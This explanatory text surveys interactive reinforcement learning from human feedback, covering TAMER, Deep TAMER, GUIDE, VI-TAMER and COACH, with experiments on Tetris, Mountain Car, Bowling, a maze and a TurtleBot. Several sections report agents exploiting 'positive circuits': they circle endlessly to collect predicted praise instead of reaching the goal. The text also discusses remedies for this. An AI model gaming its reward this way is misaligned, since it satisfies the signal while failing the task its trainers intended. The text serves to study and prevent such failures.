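Another way to handle the delay is to divide each reward among several actions. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes a version in which each action receives a share of every nearby signal, and the model learns from the total. The punishment above would give −0.25 to the second most recent step and −0.375 to each of the two before it.

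### Tetris: fast learning, modest scores

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. They pressed "p" for approval and "n" for disapproval, and practised before the run that counted. The trainer of the best agent won a prize. By the third game, the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this average with published results for programs that learned from the game's score alone.

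| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods use policy search. They try many sets of weights, keep those that score well and vary them further, without estimating the value of any state or action. They showed no learning for the first 500 and 100 games respectively, but eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as TAMER.

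TAMER's lead over the relational method is less clear than it looks in the table. One version of that method reached about 42 lines by its third game, but its developers rejected it because it no longer performed that well by the fifth. Knox and Stone's attempt with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values from programmed reward, took hundreds of games to reach about 30 lines.

Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game and said they did not think they could improve the agent further. Most agents therefore played with a fixed policy from the sixth game on, and their scores varied with the luck of the pieces. One of these agents cleared 809 lines in a single game.

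The features alone cannot explain the low ceiling, because some of the far stronger programs used the same kind of linear model. Knox and Stone suggest that the constant step size may be a cause, and that a weighted sum of these 22 numbers may be good enough to pick excellent moves but not to predict a person's rewards. The trainers may also have limited the agent, since an agent that learns only from a person's approval cannot learn distinctions the person does not make.

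Comparing algorithms by the number of games they need also favours TAMER. A computer can play thousands of games of Tetris overnight at almost no cost, whereas every game with a trainer takes someone's time. The number of attempts matters more in tasks where each one is expensive, such as those that wear out a robot, and Knox and Stone recommend TAMER mainly for these.

### Mountain Car: a closer contest

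The Mountain Car experiment compared TAMER with a much stronger baseline, Sarsa(λ), which performs well on this task. Knox and Stone gave Sarsa(λ) the same kind of model as TAMER. They tuned one Sarsa agent for the best total reward over 3 episodes and another for the best total over 20, adjusting one setting at a time for fifty rounds or more. The programmed reward, which the TAMER agents never received, was −1 per time step, so a higher total meant reaching the hilltop sooner.

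Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, and Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice. The written instructions told trainers to drive the car themselves beforehand, until they had a clear idea of the fastest way up.

On average, the TAMER agents beat the Sarsa agent tuned for 3 episodes throughout the run. They beat the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes for the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. Their total reward stayed higher than that of either Sarsa agent for the whole run. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the one tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, but four people are too few to show that background makes no difference.

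In Mountain Car, human training again had an early advantage, but the two methods were roughly equal when the runs stopped at 20 episodes. Knox and Stone conclude that human training reaches a good policy after very few attempts, while a well-tuned agent learning from programmed reward ends up better after many more. Mountain Car supports the first claim more directly than the second, for which the evidence comes mainly from Tetris.

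### Deep TAMER

Both experiments depended on a person choosing good features in advance. An agent that sees only the pixels on a screen has no such features, and a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses poorly predicts whether a move was good. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network, which can learn its own features.

Deep networks usually need far more examples than a person can supply. Warnell and colleagues tested their agent on the Atari game Bowling, where its input was the two latest screen images, or 51,200 numbers. To shrink this input, they first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The training images came from random play, so this stage needed no trainer. They then kept and froze the compressing half, which turns the two images into 100 numbers. They used the trainer's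 feedback to train only a small network on top, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions: do nothing, move up, move down and bowl.

The agent also reuses feedback by storing every signal in a replay buffer, together with the actions the signal might refer to. It learns from a new signal immediately, and every 10 time steps it learns again from a random sample of old ones. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the agent made about 4 updates from new feedback and 10 from stored feedback.

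The rule for dividing credit changed as well. TAMER compares the signal with a single prediction, the credit-weighted sum over the recent actions. Deep TAMER compares the signal with each action's prediction separately and weights each squared error by that action's credit:

loss = credit × (Ĥ(s,a) − h)²

In the car example, TAMER would have zero error if it predicted +0.2 for the good step and −1.4 for the braking, because 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × (−1.4) = −1, which equals the signal. Its rule can therefore put all the blame on the braking, which happens to be right here. Deep TAMER would still push both predictions towards −1. Its rule fits the assumption that a signal refers to one action, because its total loss is the expected squared error when that action is unknown. Warnell and colleagues thought this rule was closer to what trainers mean, but did not test it separately from their other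 changes.

Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. The agents overtook the trainers' average score after 7 minutes and had passed a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Agents that nine people trained with the original linear TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time, and neither did two leading deep reinforcement learning methods. Even with days of training, several such methods scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270.

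This is strong evidence that people can train an agent from pixels in minutes, and to a higher level of skill than their own. However, Warnell and colleagues tested only one game, Bowling, and it suits the method. The game gives a programmed reward only after each roll, so it is hard to learn from the score, but anyone can see whether a roll went well.

The trainers also did not behave quite as TAMER assumes. They tended to wait until the pins had fallen, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the action that mattered, so they were judging results instead of predicting them. Warnell and colleagues allowed for this with a delay of up to 4 seconds. At 20 steps per second, that spreads each signal over about 76 steps, and the method relies on the replay buffer to average out the imprecision. When they instead concentrated the credit on the last second or so, with eight other trainers, the agents did worse.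 The right delay therefore depends on how soon the trainer can tell whether an action was good, which varies from task to task.

Other researchers have tried to get more out of each signal. In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, Karalus and Lindner (2021) let the trainer punish an action and also say which action would have been better, or in which state the action would have been right. The agent uses this correction as a second labelled example. It learned faster with these corrections, especially early on. However, the trainers were programs that already knew how to do the tasks, so the experiment does not show how often people could give such corrections or how good they would be.

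### The approach in 2025 and 2026

*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still follows the 2009 method closely, with a discount factor of 0, no update when the trainer is silent and a learning rate of 0.01. For harder tasks, though, recent systems tend to keep the reward predictor but drop the rule of looking only one step ahead.

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest tests, with 50 trainers who had no experience of the tasks. While the agent played, the trainers rated it continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. GUIDE adds these ratings to the game's programmed reward and maximises the return, with a discount factor of 0.99. Meanwhile, a network learns to predict the ratings, and it replaces the trainer after 10 minutes. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues built an updated Deep TAMER that handles continuous actions.

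In a modified version of Bowling, all the methods did about equally well, including one that learned from the score alone. In two games where the agent searches a maze for a treasure or a moving opponent, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than Deep TAMER's, averaged over all 50 trainers. Unlike Deep TAMER, GUIDE also learned from the programmed reward, so the gap does not isolate the effect of looking further ahead. It does show that Deep TAMER's success in Bowling did not carry over to tasks where the agent has to explore.

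People change the reward they give for the same behaviour, as the dog-training experiments showed, and this is the weak point of such predictors. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers and found very different ratings for near-identical moments of play. They then trained the network to predict which behaviour a trainer had rated higher, rather than to reproduce the numbers. They compared ratings that the trainer had given within the same five seconds, when standards had little time to shift. With the 15 trainers who had scored best on a set of cognitive tests, this worked better than predicting the numbers in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse in the treasure game, until Ji and Chen combined the 50 trainers' models by a vote.

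On physical robots, people now often judge whole attempts. In *USER* (2026), operators give a robot 1 for success and 0 for failure. On a peg-insertion task, a trained reward model did about as well as these human labels. People can give such labels reliably, but the robot then has to work out which movements led to the outcome, a problem TAMER was designed to avoid.

Ratings of whole attempts become inconsistent again when the scale is finer. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people sorted recorded attempts into rating classes and often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar programmed rewards. Still, agents trained on a model of those ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on ratings from a consistent simulated teacher.

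## How far ahead the agent should look

A TAMER agent looks only one step ahead, so its trainer has to judge where each action will lead. A designer could make the trainer's job easier by keeping the reward predictor and using its output as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, which also counts the later rewards an action leads to. Such an agent could plan its own route to a goal, and the trainer might only have to reward it for getting there.

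Programmers who write their own reward function rarely set the discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, were the first to point out that people who built agents for human trainers had mostly set it lower. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75, Cobot's was 0.7 and TAMER's was 0. A controller for an artificial limb used 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value. Knox and Stone argued that there was a good reason for this pattern.

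### Positive circuits

Their argument starts from the fact that many tasks let an agent return to a state it has already been in. The frog can walk in a circle, or bump into a wall and stay put. Since trainers tend to praise more than they criticise, at least one such loop is likely to be a positive circuit, with a net gain on every lap. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the rewards. With a discount factor of 1, an agent that circles forever can expect an infinite return, while the return for finishing is finite however much the trainer gives at the goal, so the best policy is never to finish.

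A discount factor below 1 makes the loop's return finite too. A loop that earns r at every step is worth

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

Suppose a loop earns 0.5 per step, and a path to the goal earns 1, then 1, then 10. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 and the path is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 × 10, or about 11.8, so the agent stays in the loop and never reaches the goal. At γ = 0.7, the loop is worth about 1.7 and the path 6.6, so the agent goes to the goal.

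| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of the path | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | finish |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 6.6 | finish |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 | finish |
| 0.95 | 10 | 11.0 | finish |
| 0.99 | 50 | 11.8 | circle |
| 1 | infinite | 12 | circle |

Finishing stops being worthwhile for the agent when the discount factor rises above about 0.955. At 0.99, the trainer would have to give the last step a reward of 49 instead of 10 to make finishing worthwhile, and at 1 no reward would be large enough.

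The safe range of discount factors depends on the trainer's numbers, which the designer does not know in advance. In the corridor from the first section, the trainer gave +1 for every step forward, including the last. At any discount factor above about 0.62, that robot earns more discounted reward by turning back from the water. Only a discount factor of 0 makes circuits harmless whatever the trainer does.

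A time limit does not remove the problem either. Ho and colleagues point out that a virtual dog with ten steps a day could walk the six-step lap through the garden first and still have time to reach the house.

Researchers already knew that badly designed programmed rewards could create such loops. Knox and Stone connected the loops to the way people praise. A later section describes a kind of added reward that cannot create them.

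### VI-TAMER

To test the argument, Knox and Stone needed an agent that reliably finds whatever behaviour earns the most predicted reward. If a weaker agent had failed to reach the goal, they could not have told whether its objective or its algorithm caused the failure.

Their agent, VI-TAMER, runs two processes side by side. One is TAMER's reward predictor, which learns Ĥ(s,a) from the trainer's key presses. The other is value iteration, a standard planning method that goes through all the states again and again and updates the value of each:

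V(s) ← max over a of [ Ĥ(s,a) + γ × Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′) ]

T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The new value of a state is the predicted reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The agent takes the action with the highest value in the brackets. With γ = 0, the second term disappears and the agent behaves like TAMER.

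In the corridor, suppose the predictor has learned +1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, and γ is 0.99. All values start at 0, and the value of Water stays at 0 because the episode ends there.

First sweep: V(Far) = 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

V(Near) = the larger of 1 (forward) and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 (back), which is 1

Second sweep: V(Far) = 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99

V(Near) = the larger of 1 (forward) and 0.99 × 1.99 = 1.97 (back), which is 1.97

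After only two sweeps, a robot standing next to the water would turn round. With further sweeps, both values climb to about 50.

In the frog maze, VI-TAMER sweeps all 30 cells about 40 times between moves, so its behaviour lags only a few steps behind the trainer's latest feedback. Knox and Stone could therefore attribute differences between groups to the discount factor. However, the agent had a complete map of the maze, which a robot in an unfamiliar house would lack.

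### More approval, worse driving

In the first experiment, Knox and Stone reused the feedback of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. They built a fixed reward predictor from each person's feedback and had new agents learn from these predictors at 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. The agents used a version of Sarsa(λ) that also searched up to three steps ahead. They trained for 4,000 episodes, and each episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the hilltop.

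At a discount factor (γ) of 1, all 19 predictors led to the worst possible performance, with the car still short of the hilltop after 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every predictor, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The agents had learned to maximise predicted reward by staying off the hilltop. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with γ = 1, and each kept driving round roughly the same circuit. The agents had driven well early in training and failed later, so a short test could have missed the problem.

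These trainers had trained agents that maximized only the next reward. They might have given different feedback to an agent that looked further ahead, especially if they had seen it driving in circles. Knox and Stone therefore let people train VI-TAMER live in the frog maze. They randomly assigned each trainer to one of five discount factors, and training stopped once the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, mostly for errors and too little feedback, 42 trainers remained.

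Success fell as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone published the rates only as a bar chart, but the results of their significance tests match the following counts of agents that reached the water all five times:

| Discount factor | Agents that reached the water five times |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 | 1 of 7 |

No test was done that would reveal the count for the seven agents with a discount factor of 0.99. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 0.9 is statistically significant, as is the difference between 0 and 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 is not.

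In each group where some agents never reached the water, those agents had a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any agent that did. The higher the discount factor, the less positive reward an agent could get and still succeed.

Because the maze has only 30 cells, Knox and Stone could also search each trainer's learned rewards for positive circuits. They found at least one for 35 of the 42 trainers, or 83.3%. (In their preview of the experiments they give 86.6%, which does not match the count.) Even among trainers who gave more punishment than reward, half created a circuit. The seven trainers without circuits all had agents with a discount factor of 0.7 or more, so all ten trainers in the γ = 0 group created positive circuits. All ten of their agents still found the water, which is the clearest evidence in the experiment that circuits do not harm an agent that ignores future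 reward.

The dog-training task gave a similar result. Ho and colleagues calculated the best behaviour for a learner with a discount factor of 0.99, and found that the feedback of 38 of their 39 participants would have sent it round in a loop. Such loops seem to fade only partly as trainers stop praising what the agent has mastered. In an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people trained one dog whose programmed behaviour improved over a week of game days. On the eighth day it walked the six-step lap, and 24 of the 37 still gave it more reward than punishment for this.

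### Making the task continue

A far-sighted agent avoids the goal because the rewards stop there. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, removed this penalty for reaching the goal by making the task continuing instead of episodic. When the frog steps into the water, it returns to the start, and the rewards it earns afterwards count towards the value of that step. In the earlier example, the path with rewards of 1, 1 and 10 now repeats forever. At γ = 0.99 it is worth about 397, while the loop is worth 50.

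Uniform generosity is also harmless in continuing tasks. If a trainer adds the same amount c to every reward, the value of every state rises by c / (1 − γ), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. In an episodic task, the same bonus favours longer episodes.

The remedy of making the task continue still requires, roughly speaking, that the route to the goal earn more per step than any loop does. Some of Ho and colleagues' participants rewarded the dog for every step onto the path. A dog trained this way could earn about as much by pacing up and down as by going home, so making the task continue would give it little reason to prefer the house.

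A designer could instead make every reward negative, so that every loop lowers the agent's total reward. Knox and Stone reject this because the agent would then try to end the episode as fast as possible. That works if the episode can end only at the goal, but if it can also end in a pit that is closer than the goal, the agent will go into the pit.

Knox and Stone repeated the frog experiment with the continuing version of the task and 107 trainers. The agents now did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Those at 0.99 did best, with 19 of 23 reaching the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. At a discount factor of 1, an endless task makes all positive sums of reward infinite, so comparing them is meaningless. In the groups with discount factors up to 0.9, agents that received more praise now did better, as one would expect. They report that this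 experiment was the first to successfully train a far-sighted agent with live human reward alone.

### The goal or only the route

A designer needs some other reason to build a far-sighted agent if it performs no better than a short-sighted one. Knox and Stone expected a far-sighted agent to learn where the water was, while an agent with γ = 0 would learn only which moves its trainer liked. They ran two tests on the agents that had already learned to reach the water five times.

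In one test, the researchers placed the frog in each of ten cells away from the shortest route and gave it 100 steps to find the water. The higher the discount factor, the more often the agents succeeded, and 18 of the 19 agents trained at 0.99 reached the water from all ten cells. An agent with a discount factor of 0 has little basis for choosing a move in a cell where the trainer has never seen it, because it has learned no rewards for the moves there. A far-sighted agent can plan a way back to cells where it expects reward. That ability may be enough to pass this test, since an agent that rejoined the familiar route would then follow it to the water. The groups may also have differed in how often they had visited the ten cells during training.

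The other test is harder to pass by retracing the route. Knox and Stone blocked a cell two steps before the water, so the agent had to find a detour that its trainer had not prepared it for. Nine of the 19 agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the water, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1 and none at discount factors below 0.9.

The mixed result may come from what the trainers chose to communicate. If a trainer rewards only arrival, a far-sighted agent learns where the goal is and has to work out the route itself. But a trainer who gives +1 for every step along the preferred route and −1 for every other step communicates only the route, whatever the discount factor. Participants' descriptions of their own strategies suggest that this step-by-step training is common.

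### When the agent plans only nearby

VI-TAMER can update every state 40 times between moves because its task has only 30 states. Tetris has far too many possible boards for that. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), therefore spend most of their updates on states the agent has just visited or could soon reach. Knox and Stone built a version of their agent with this local bias. It plans by simulating sequences of up to 40 moves from its current cell, and it updates only the values of those moves.

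With a discount factor of 0.99 and the continuing version of the maze, the original agent first reached the water after a median of 70 steps, while the locally biased agent took 250. The locally biased agent made fewer updates, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains much of the difference. Each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the possible sequences by four, so even four times as many updates would have extended its thorough search by less than one move.

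They suspect that praise is the problem again. All values start at 0. Praise raises the values of the cells around the agent, but distant cells stay at 0 because the agent has not yet considered them. The agent then stays in the familiar area, where values are highest, and its trainer never gets a chance to reward the moves near the water that would lead the agent to it.

Programmers often solve this kind of problem by starting with high values for everything, which makes an agent try whatever it has not tried yet. With a human trainer, this could cause a worse problem, because the agent would keep doing things the trainer had just punished, and the trainer would conclude that it was not responding to the feedback. Knox and Stone think mildly raised starting values might work, but they did not test them.

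For locally biased agents, making the task continue gave no clear improvement in the maze. In Mountain Car, it helped at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, but performance above 0.9 was still poor. The car did best on average at 0.7, reaching the hilltop about eight steps sooner than at 0, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

A final experiment added a black pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. In the continuing version, the agent that planned over the whole maze again did best. In the episodic version, the locally biased agent succeeded more often than the full planner. Knox and Stone attribute this to the weaker planner being worse at finding the positive circuits. Weaker planning can therefore help when an agent has the wrong objective.

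### Safety against micromanagement

Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted agents for practical use, and far-sighted agents with continuing tasks for research. Their results support the first recommendation well, at least for tasks with a goal. A discount factor of 0 made circuits harmless without assuming anything about how people praise, and required no map or planner.

The trainer has to micromanage a short-sighted agent. The agent can learn a policy from human reward but not the purpose behind it, so the trainer must judge its moves all the way to the goal. If something blocks the route, the trainer has to come back and teach a new one. The agent is also unlikely to find a better route than the one the trainer has in mind, whereas a far-sighted agent that knew the goal might. This is a small burden in a maze with a 19-step route, but it grows with the number of situations an agent can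 meet.

Most of the evidence for looking further ahead comes from the 19 successful agents in one small maze, and fewer than half of those found the detour. A moderate discount factor such as 0.7 did little measurable harm in these experiments but brought no clear benefit, and it would be too high in the corridor. GUIDE's later success with a discount factor of 0.99 does not settle how far ahead an agent should look, because its agents did not depend on approval alone.

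Robot builders still have to consider positive circuits, loops in which too much praise can trap a far-sighted agent. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes this danger and proposes making TAMER more robust to trainers' positive bias.

All the remedies so far assume that an agent can sensibly add up the trainer's numbers. In 2012, Knox and Stone acknowledged that "human reward" might turn out to be the wrong name for them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, follows MacGlashan and colleagues in classing human feedback as mathematically distinct from the reward in a Markov decision process and better represented as an advantage.

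## Reading feedback as a verdict on current behaviour

An agent can read each human reward as an advantage, meaning a verdict on how one action compares with what the agent usually does. It then makes that action more or less likely, without needing to add the rewards up. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea.

### Why praise fades

Behaviour analysts, who study how reward and punishment change behaviour, teach animal trainers to praise a good action less as the animal adopts it and to respond more strongly to large changes than to small ones. They also teach trainers to reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then punish it once the animal can do better. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would do all of this automatically.

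V(s) is the average of the action values in a state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, so the advantage of the robot's usual action in the corridor fell to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues show what happens to the other actions using an example with a bad, a middling and a best action.

Suppose the virtual dog's three routes have action values of 0, 4 and 10, and the dog already behaves perfectly everywhere else, so the values stay fixed. The table gives the advantages when the dog takes one route 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

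| The dog's usual route | V | Advantage of bad route | Advantage of middling route | Advantage of best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.7 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +9.3 |
| Middling | 4.1 | −4.1 | −0.1 | +5.9 |
| Best | 9.2 | −9.2 | −5.2 | +0.8 |

A trainer praises the middling route if the dog usually tramples the green tiles, but punishes it if the dog usually takes the best route. Praise for the best route shrinks from 9.3 to 0.8 as the dog learns it. The real trainers in the virtual-dog study were harsher than this on a dog that kept taking the middling route, but they also switched from reward to punishment.

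Fading praise also saves the trainer work. The trainer can stop giving feedback when the agent behaves well and resume if its behaviour gets worse, without switching the agent from a training mode to a working mode.

### Changing the policy directly

COACH is a variant of an older family of algorithms called actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second model that estimates values. After each action, the critic calculates how much better or worse things went than expected, which on average equals the action's advantage, and the actor changes accordingly. In COACH, a person replaces the critic. The agent needs neither a value estimate nor a reward predictor, and the trainer's feedback f goes straight into the update:

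change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, α is the step size, and π(s,a) is the probability of the action the agent took. The gradient ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which changing θ raises that probability fastest. Positive feedback moves θ in this direction and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. The agent takes likely actions more often, and so updates them more often. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for this.

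A common kind of policy gives each action a preference and picks actions with probabilities proportional to e raised to their preferences. In the corridor, a robot with a preference of 0 for both forward and back chooses each half the time. It steps forward, and the trainer gives +1. With a step size of 0.5, the preference for forward rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and the preference for back falls by the same amount. The robot now goes forward with 62% probability. Had the probability already been 95%, the same +1 would have raised it only to 95.2%.

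The argument that COACH converges relies on an established result. If the average feedback on each action is Q(s,a) minus an amount that does not depend on the action, the updates follow the gradient of the expected return. Subtracting V(s) gives the advantage, but any other amount that depends only on the state would also work. So a trainer who gives the same small amount of extra praise for every action in a state does not change the average update, but that extra praise can trap an agent that adds up its rewards.

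Q depends on the agent's current policy, so a perfect trainer would have to know how likely the agent is to take each action, now and later, and what each action would lead to. MacGlashan and colleagues accept that a real trainer can only estimate the policy by watching the agent. Even perfect feedback guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

### Delays and long sequences

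The version of COACH for live training also has to connect each signal to the right actions. It does this with an eligibility trace, a running record e of the update directions for past actions. At every step the agent shrinks the old record by a factor λ and adds the direction for the action it took d steps earlier, where d allows for the trainer's reaction time. When feedback arrives, the agent changes the policy along the whole record:

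e ← λe + ∇π/π for the action d steps ago

θ ← θ + α × f × e

A trainer may want to comment on the last half-second or on everything the agent has done since it set off. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore kept two traces for their robot, which acted every 33 milliseconds. Signals of +1 and −1 used λ = 0.95, so an action lost half its weight in about 0.45 seconds. A signal of +4 used λ = 0.9999, so an action still had about 70% of its weight after two minutes. The delay d was 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds.

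### Three kinds of simulated trainer

Before using a robot, MacGlashan and colleagues compared learning rules on an 8-by-5 grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of +5, and stepping on any cell along the direct route to it gave -1. A program acted as the trainer and gave one of three kinds of feedback: the task rewards alone, the task rewards plus +1 for every correct move, or the exact advantage of each move under the agent's current policy. They ran each combination of learning rule and feedback 99 times.

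| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Praise for correct moves | Failed, by avoiding the end of the episode | Did well | Did almost as well as TAMER |
| Exact advantage | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

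In this experiment, TAMER did well with advantages only in its median run, and only after about ten episodes. Later work has cited the experiment more broadly, as showing that TAMER does well with advantages.

As expected, each algorithm did well with the feedback it was designed for. COACH also handled praise for correct moves, which is a more useful result because a designer cannot choose how people give feedback. However, the program could read the agent's policy exactly, which no person can do.

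### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It could go forward or back, turn either way, or do nothing. Its input consisted of features that picked out the colours of a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder, and the trainer could not see these features. The trainer, one of the researchers, gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller.

The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, including the time to check that it worked:

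- go to the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near
- back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- go to the cylinder

The trainer taught the first three directly and built the last two from parts. For the back-and-forth task, the robot learned to approach the ball and turn away when close, then separately learned the same for the cylinder. When both were present, it went back and forth between them. For the last task, the trainer used the ball as a lure, a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, then followed it to the cylinder, where a +4 reward reinforced the whole trip. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

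TAMER learned the first three behaviours but neither of the last two. It failed with the lure because it is designed to credit feedback only to actions in the previous fraction of a second, so it cannot reward a whole trip. The other failure is more informative about how TAMER interprets feedback. While TAMER was learning about the cylinder, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course when it should have gone back.

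MacGlashan and colleagues call these results qualitative, and they are more a demonstration of COACH than a comparison of the two algorithms. The only trainer knew how both algorithms worked, and deliberately reduced praise over time and varied its strength, which suits COACH. The study shows that COACH can learn quickly from noisy camera images at thirty decisions a second, but not whether an untrained owner could get the same results.

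### How praise can switch off a correct action

To explain the forgetting, MacGlashan and colleagues built a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned a correct action. The TurtleBot had to stay put whenever it could see the ball, and go forward if it could see only the cylinder. The trainer first showed it the ball alone and, when it stayed, gave reward in many rapid presses that added up to a large signal. The trainer then taught it to go forward with the cylinder alone. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying, it drove forward.

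Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the reward predictor has learned a weight of 5 for staying when the ball is visible and 3 for going forward when the cylinder is visible, and every other weight is 0. With both objects in view, the predictions are 5 for staying and 3 for going forward, so the robot stays. The trainer gives +1. TAMER treats this as a measurement of how much reward staying earns, and finds that it predicted too much:

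error = 1 − 5 = −4

With a step size of 0.3, the weights for staying with the ball in view and staying with the cylinder in view both fall by 1.2:

new prediction for staying = (5 − 1.2) + (0 − 1.2) = 2.6

The predicted reward for going forward is still 3, so the robot goes forward. A second +1 for staying would have lowered the prediction for staying further. The trainer would have done better to give no feedback, because TAMER skips its update when there is no signal.

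COACH does not compare the reward with a prediction, so any positive number makes the action more likely and silence changes nothing. A trainer can therefore praise a mastered action weakly or not at all without harm. The drawback is that the trainer cannot use weak praise to signal disappointment. If a trainer gives +4 for the best route and +1 for a detour, every +1 still makes the detour more likely, so COACH depends on the trainer to give negative rewards for the detour once the dog can do better.

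### What the convergence proofs cover

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* examines COACH under three kinds of consistent feedback: the task's immediate reward, the advantage, and a score of 1 for each action that matches the trainer's intended policy and 0 for any other. It finds that COACH can settle on a poor policy because its update has no discount factor.

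In the paper's example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five states. Going left earns 4 and then 10, and going right earns 10 at once. With a discount factor of γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when the task's discount factor is below 0.6.

The proposed repair, episodic COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t of an episode by γᵗ. It starts a new trace in each episode and does not let the trace fade. The paper proves that this version converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly to a local optimum or to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but a nearby policy is better.

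With a trace that never fades, every signal affects all the earlier actions in the episode, so the algorithm adds up the feedback that follows each action. This is correct for immediate rewards and harmless for advantages, because later advantages average zero. The coin-flipping robot next to the water, for example, has an advantage of +5 half the time and −5 the other half.

Adding up feedback over time is riskier when each correct action earns a 1. The proof compares policies by their total praise over an endless sequence of steps, where no policy can beat one that is right every time. But if the task ends at the goal, a positive circuit can again earn more than finishing. In the corridor, pacing earns more than walking into the water at any discount factor above about 0.62, so an algorithm that maximised this sum would converge on pacing.

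The paper is inconsistent about advantage feedback, the case that matters most for COACH. According to its abstract, the original algorithm can be suboptimal under all three kinds of feedback, but a later passage says it should converge with advantages, as MacGlashan and colleagues argued. Even then, the algorithm omits the discount, so it weights early and late steps equally, unlike the discounted objective. This probably matters less in practice than the assumption that feedback is consistent, which the new proofs keep.

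### Deep COACH

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to agents whose only input is pixels. Like Deep TAMER, their Deep COACH has a frozen image encoder and learns repeatedly from stored feedback. Each stored item is a window of up to ten steps that ends with the trainer's signal.

Deep COACH's other main change is a term in the update that pulls the action probabilities towards equality. The original COACH, running on the same image features, sometimes locked into one action that no amount of feedback could change. One possible reason is that its update rule barely lowers the probability of a punished action when that probability is already high. In the corridor example, punishment lowers it only from 95% to 94.8%, and an agent that always takes its most likely action never tries the others. With the added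 term, a few signals are enough to change which action is most likely, so the trainer sees a response.

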